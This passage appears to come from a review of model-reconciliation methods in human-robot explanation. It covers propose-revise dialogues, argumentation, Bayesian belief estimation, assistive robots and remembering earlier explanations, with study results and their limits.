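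The evidence favours leaning cautiously towards saying more, rather than treating the two errors as equally bad in general. The penalty for each redundant fact should rise as time or attention runs short. The factor of nine is uncertain because it comes from volunteers who read about a kitchen and compared written explanations without having to act on them. None of the experiments lasted more than a few hours, so they can't show whether people eventually stop listening to a robot that keeps telling them what they already know.

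## Systems that question the person before or while explaining

A robot can also find out what someone believes by talking to them. Conditional explanations include questions, but only about beliefs already on the robot's list. Other systems start with no estimate of the person's model and use the person's objections to find where it differs from the robot's.

### Propose, evaluate, revise

In Ho and Tran's method, the robot first presents its plan without explanation. The person checks the plan against their own beliefs, then accepts it, says why they think it can't work, offers a shorter plan, or points out that the robot has told them something they already knew. The robot uses this reply to work out which facts to add or drop, and then tries the shortest explanation it has not yet offered.

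This can help the listener who thinks Fetch cannot tuck its arm while holding a block, whom even a full-difference explanation could not help. Fetch presents its four steps: pick up, tuck, move, put down. The person objects that the second step is impossible because the hand is full. This objection reveals the false belief, so nobody had to list it in advance. Fetch finds no requirement for an empty hand in its own model and tells the person so. The person now agrees that the plan works but offers a shorter one that skips the tuck. Fetch tests this plan in its own model, where the move fails because the arm is out and the torso is up. If Fetch then says that moving requires a tucked arm, the person can no longer find a shorter plan and accepts Fetch's.

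If Fetch mentions the crouching rule instead, the person expects a separate crouch and objects again. Fetch then drops that rule and tries the tucking rule. The method applies each new proposal to the person's original beliefs, as if they had never heard the rejected one. A real person would remember the crouching rule and still find the plan impossible. They could say so, but the robot would already be wrong about what they know.

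The dialogue also ends as soon as the two sides agree on a plan, so the person's wrong rule about unstacking blocks went undetected in Ho and Tran's first example. In a second task that exposes the error, block A stands on B, which stands on C, and the goal is to put C on B. The robot needs six steps, but the person proposes a four-step plan that starts by lifting A off C. Since A is not on C, the robot can tell that the person has the wrong rule.

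Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 planning problems with a second program in the person's place. The two programs agreed after one to seven rounds, and the explanations matched those of methods that are given the person's model. A long explanation did not need many rounds, because one objection can list several obstacles. One dialogue conveyed 41 facts in three rounds. The slowest dialogue took 69 minutes, almost all of it spent on planning. For five of the six kinds of error they tested, Ho and Tran only deleted parts of the robot's model, so the tests provide little evidence about extra false beliefs like the one about tucking.

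### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Ho and Tran assume that the two sides share a vocabulary, communicate perfectly and tell the truth. Without a shared vocabulary, the robot that plans over numbered waypoints would not know which fact to correct if the commander objected that the east stairwell is unsafe. This would be a missed explanation, even though the commander had said what was wrong.

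Imperfect communication can cause longer-lasting errors. When the person says they already know a fact, the robot adds it to a list of facts it will not offer again. If it misheard them, it will withhold that fact for the rest of the dialogue. The same happens if the person falsely claims to know a fact to avoid looking ignorant. If they say "I see" just to end the conversation, the robot wrongly counts its plan as understood.

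The method also requires the person to plan perfectly, because they have to look for a better plan after every proposal. Players in the rescue game often failed to ask about plans that were not the best on their own map, so people using this method may also accept a plan too soon.

### Arguing with a household robot

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of exchange to conclusions of any sort. The person asks about a conclusion, and the robot gives facts that imply it. The person can then question or argue against one of those facts, and the robot can argue back. The dialogue ends when the person has no more questions or objections.

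The researchers prove that every such dialogue ends successfully, meaning that the conclusion follows once the person adds the robot's arguments to their beliefs and drops whatever conflicts with them. The person has to understand the robot's reasons but doesn't have to agree with them, and the researchers assume this understanding in their proof.

Their study tested this with 97 people, who read about a new household robot, Roomie, that would not connect to the internet. The app showed it as connected, the cable was secure, and a flashing light suggested that the internet port was in use. In fact, the app was out of date, the licence had expired, and the light meant the battery was low. One group got a single model-reconciliation explanation, based on the assumption that they knew what they had read in the introduction. The others could choose questions from a menu and stop whenever they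 liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions.

| | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average of 1. The group with the single explanation averaged only 0.30, which suggests that they had false beliefs and were not merely uninformed. Some of their wrong answers matched the misleading clues in the introduction, such as the idea that the light meant the port was in use. At most 30 percent of the group could say why Roomie was offline, which was the question the explanation was supposed to answer. This is a missed explanation in real people, even though the robot had a reasonable estimate of what they had read.

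The study is weaker evidence that the dialogue itself helped. People who asked more questions also got more information, and nobody received the same information in one long explanation. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more interested ones may have asked more. The menu also suggested objections participants might not have thought of.

Vasileiou and colleagues also ran dialogues between two programs with randomly generated beliefs. In 62 of 64 settings, the dialogues brought the two sets of beliefs closer together than a single explanation did. But the measure of closeness counts shared statements and their consequences, so saying more tends to raise the score, and the longest dialogue had 556 moves.

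### Estimating beliefs from arguments

A robot can also use a person's arguments to build an estimate that it keeps for later. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, begin with every combination of beliefs equally likely. After each argument $A$, the robot obtains a probability $p$ that the person thinks $A$ is true. If the robot made the argument, $p$ comes from the person's trust rating, which the robot first adjusts for the way people tend to misjudge probabilities. If the person made it, $p$ is how certain they sounded. The probability of each possible human model $m$ then becomes

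$$P_{\text{new}}(m)=\begin{cases} p\cdot\dfrac{P(m)}{P(A)} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m\\[2ex] (1-p)\cdot\dfrac{P(m)}{1-P(A)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P(A)$ is the total probability of the models in which $A$ held before the update.

The paper's example uses letters, but the same numbers can be applied to Fetch. The robot argues that it can drive because it can tuck its arm while holding a block. The person gives this argument a trust rating of 0.6, which the robot converts to 0.62. The person then objects, with 90 percent certainty, that the robot can't tuck its arm with a full hand.

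| Can it tuck with a block? | Can it drive with a block? | At the start | After the robot's argument | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.083 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |

The robot now estimates a 90 percent chance that the person has the false belief about tucking. It still can't tell whether the person thinks it can drive.

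The rule gives the latest statement the most weight. If the person had objected first and then given the robot's argument the same rating, the probability of the false belief would have ended at 0.36 instead of 0.9. This weighting makes sense if the argument changed their mind, but not if they answer inconsistently. Tang and colleagues assume that people's ratings are consistent and well calibrated. They also point out that a low rating doesn't show which part of an argument the person doubts.

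They tested the method on 143 people who discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an AI assistant. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue by how likely they thought each was, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the method predicted. In 55 percent of cases, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.75, meaning that they were identical or differed only by a swap of two adjacent views. Random guessing would do this well 17 percent of the time.

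The published version, *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, reports a stricter test with 184 people and up to five rounds. The researchers fitted the method to each person's earlier rounds and used it to predict their next ranking. The predictions reached 0.75 for 38 percent of people in the second round and 47 percent in the fifth. In each of these rounds, about 6 percent of the predictions were almost the reverse of the person's order. The predictions are clearly better than guesses, but a robot that relied on them would often be wrong about the person.

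The fitting also requires people to rank the possible views in earlier rounds, which is much of the questioning the robot is meant to avoid. Without fitting, the simple update rule did nearly as well, with 33 percent in the second round and 45 percent in the fifth. Participants in both studies chose their arguments from a short list, so the studies did not test whether the method can interpret objections in people's own words.

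### When the person departs from the plan

People's actions also reveal something about their beliefs. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, have the robot predict a joint plan of its own and the person's actions. If the person does something else, the robot makes a new plan. In their simulation, the person has an old floor plan and tells the robot which of four marked locations to search next. The robot always obeys, but hidden obstacles may force it to take an unexpected route.

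During training, the system asked people after every robot action whether it made sense. Zakershahrak and Zhang used 34 of these runs to train a model that labels actions as expected or not, and tried it on four new problems:

| Plan | Share of actions counted as explicable |
|---|---|
| Their planner | 82.0% |
| Ordinary planner | 67.2% |
| Plan made by people | 81.1% |

Their planner scored higher than the ordinary one on two problems and the same on the other two. It counts every action it predicts for the person as explicable, which may inflate its score. The paper does not say who judged the test plans, and it does not evaluate replanning.

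When a person departs from the robot's prediction, the robot learns that the prediction was wrong, but not why. Suppose it expected the commander to send it to room A, but the commander chooses room B. The commander may wrongly believe that the way to A is blocked, or may have heard on the radio that somebody is trapped in B. They may also have clicked on the wrong room, or not cared which room came first.

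To use the departure as evidence, the robot needs to know how likely it was under each explanation. Say there is a 20 percent chance that the commander thinks the way to A is blocked. If so, they choose B 90 percent of the time, and otherwise 30 percent. After they choose B, the probability of the false belief is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}\approx0.43$$

The robot has reason to ask about the route, but the probability of the false belief is still below 50%. If the robot replans without asking, it fixes the plan but not its model of the human, so it may make the same wrong prediction the next time it searches a similar building.

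### Working from what the user says

The wheelchair-mounted arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* gives an explanation when someone asks a question, such as why it cannot grasp the greenish cup. A language model identifies the object and action in the question and looks them up in the robot's records. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot can see the object, and what else might be blocking the action. The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the disagreement.

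The user can then contradict the robot. If the robot says it can't do something because the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the robot changes its record. If the user insists that a missing object is there, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. This corrects errors in the robot's own record, which Ho and Tran's dialogue can't do because their robot treats its own model as correct. But it also lets a mistaken user make a correct record wrong.

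The researchers tested the system on 40 situations in simulation, running each three times. It was right every time when the robot had not located an object, 79 percent of the time when an action's precondition was unmet, and 78 percent of the time when it had to suggest how to recover. The answers were judged by one of the researchers and by the same language model that had helped produce them. No users took part. The tests also left out the case in which the user wrongly thinks an action is impossible, which appeared only in a demonstration on the real robot.

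Many of the errors came from vocabulary. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a list of translations raised accuracy on unmet preconditions from 79 to 92 percent.

A request can reveal a false belief even when the user has no question. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it would not fix the error. In the paper's sample of real coding conversations, 47 percent of instructions were incomplete or wrong for the task, and the agents noticed and adapted in only 19 percent of those cases.

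They then tested six language models on 390 synthetic cases. The models usually gave better solutions when the prompt told them to infer the user's beliefs first and then use those beliefs in the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest average gain, at 13 points. So a model may be able to infer what a user believes and still not act on it unless told to. However, every case contained a mistaken belief, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model would wrongly correct a user who was right.

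### Remembering earlier explanations

In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) try to avoid repetition by recording what the robot has told each user. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has supposedly learned. When the user asks another question, the system drafts a full answer, looks for related items in the list, and shortens the answer if it finds any. The system also allows for forgetting. The probability that the user still knows something falls as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the explanation and $\lambda$ sets the rate. Under this formula, if half of users remember a fact after 30 days, about 85 percent should remember it after a week.

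The researchers tested this on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot. The system had to decide how closely an old explanation must match the new one before it counts as related:

| Match required | Related items found after a week | Answer shortened, familiar topic | Answer shortened, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 83% | 44% | 24% |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 3% |
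| Strict | 19% | 17% | 2% |

With a loose match, the system keeps track of most of what it has said but also cuts a quarter of an explanation that is entirely new to the user. With a medium match, it misses half of the related items, so the robot repeats itself more often but rarely shortens an answer the user needs in full. The medium match is the better choice if a missed explanation is much worse than a redundant one, as the kitchen ratings suggest.

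These figures measure whether the system can find its own earlier statements. The robot records an explanation as learned even if the user was not listening, and may therefore give a shorter answer weeks later. It also has no record of what users already knew, learned elsewhere or misunderstood. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study with users, and suggest comparing the robot's record with what people have learned.

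People tend to like robots that take their beliefs into account. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites studies in which people found such robots more helpful, socially competent or trustworthy, but notes that none of the studies it discusses used criteria designed for evaluating explanations.

### When a question is worth asking

Gebellí and colleagues argue that a robot often can't ask users for frequent feedback because asking interrupts the interaction. Some questions also save no time. A robot that asks "Did you know that tucking my arm also makes me crouch?" has already stated the fact, so the question takes at least as much of the person's time as a statement would. To find out what the person believes without revealing the fact, the robot has to ask a neutral question, such as "Do I need to crouch separately?", and rely on the answer.

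Suppose a person has a particular false belief with probability $p$ and a question costs $q$, while $m$ and $r$ are again the costs of a missed explanation and a redundant fact. If the robot always states the correction, the average cost of redundancy is $(1-p)r$. If it asks first, it pays for the question and also risks a missed explanation when someone with the false belief gives a misleading answer. If this happens with a fraction $e$ of such people, asking is better only when

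$$q+p\,e\,m<(1-p)\,r$$

With $p=0.2$ and $m=9r$, roughly the ratio from the kitchen ratings, suppose one in ten people with the false belief gives a misleading answer. Asking is then better only if the penalty for the question is less than 0.62 times the penalty for a redundant fact. If more than 44 percent give misleading answers, asking is worse even when the question carries no penalty. A robot with only one likely misunderstanding to address should therefore usually correct it without asking. Questions are more useful when one answer could make several facts unnecessary, or when the robot does not know which belief is wrong.

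In the second case, the robot should start the exchange, because someone who is sure of a false belief sees nothing to ask about. Roomie and the assistive robot instead wait for the person to ask. Ho and Tran's robot shows its plan first, which gives the person a chance to notice the conflict. The person can also offer their own plan, which in the blocks example exposed wrong rules that the person had no reason to doubt. A robot could ask for such a plan directly. Giving one takes longer than answering a yes-or-no question, but the person does not have to know where they are mistaken.
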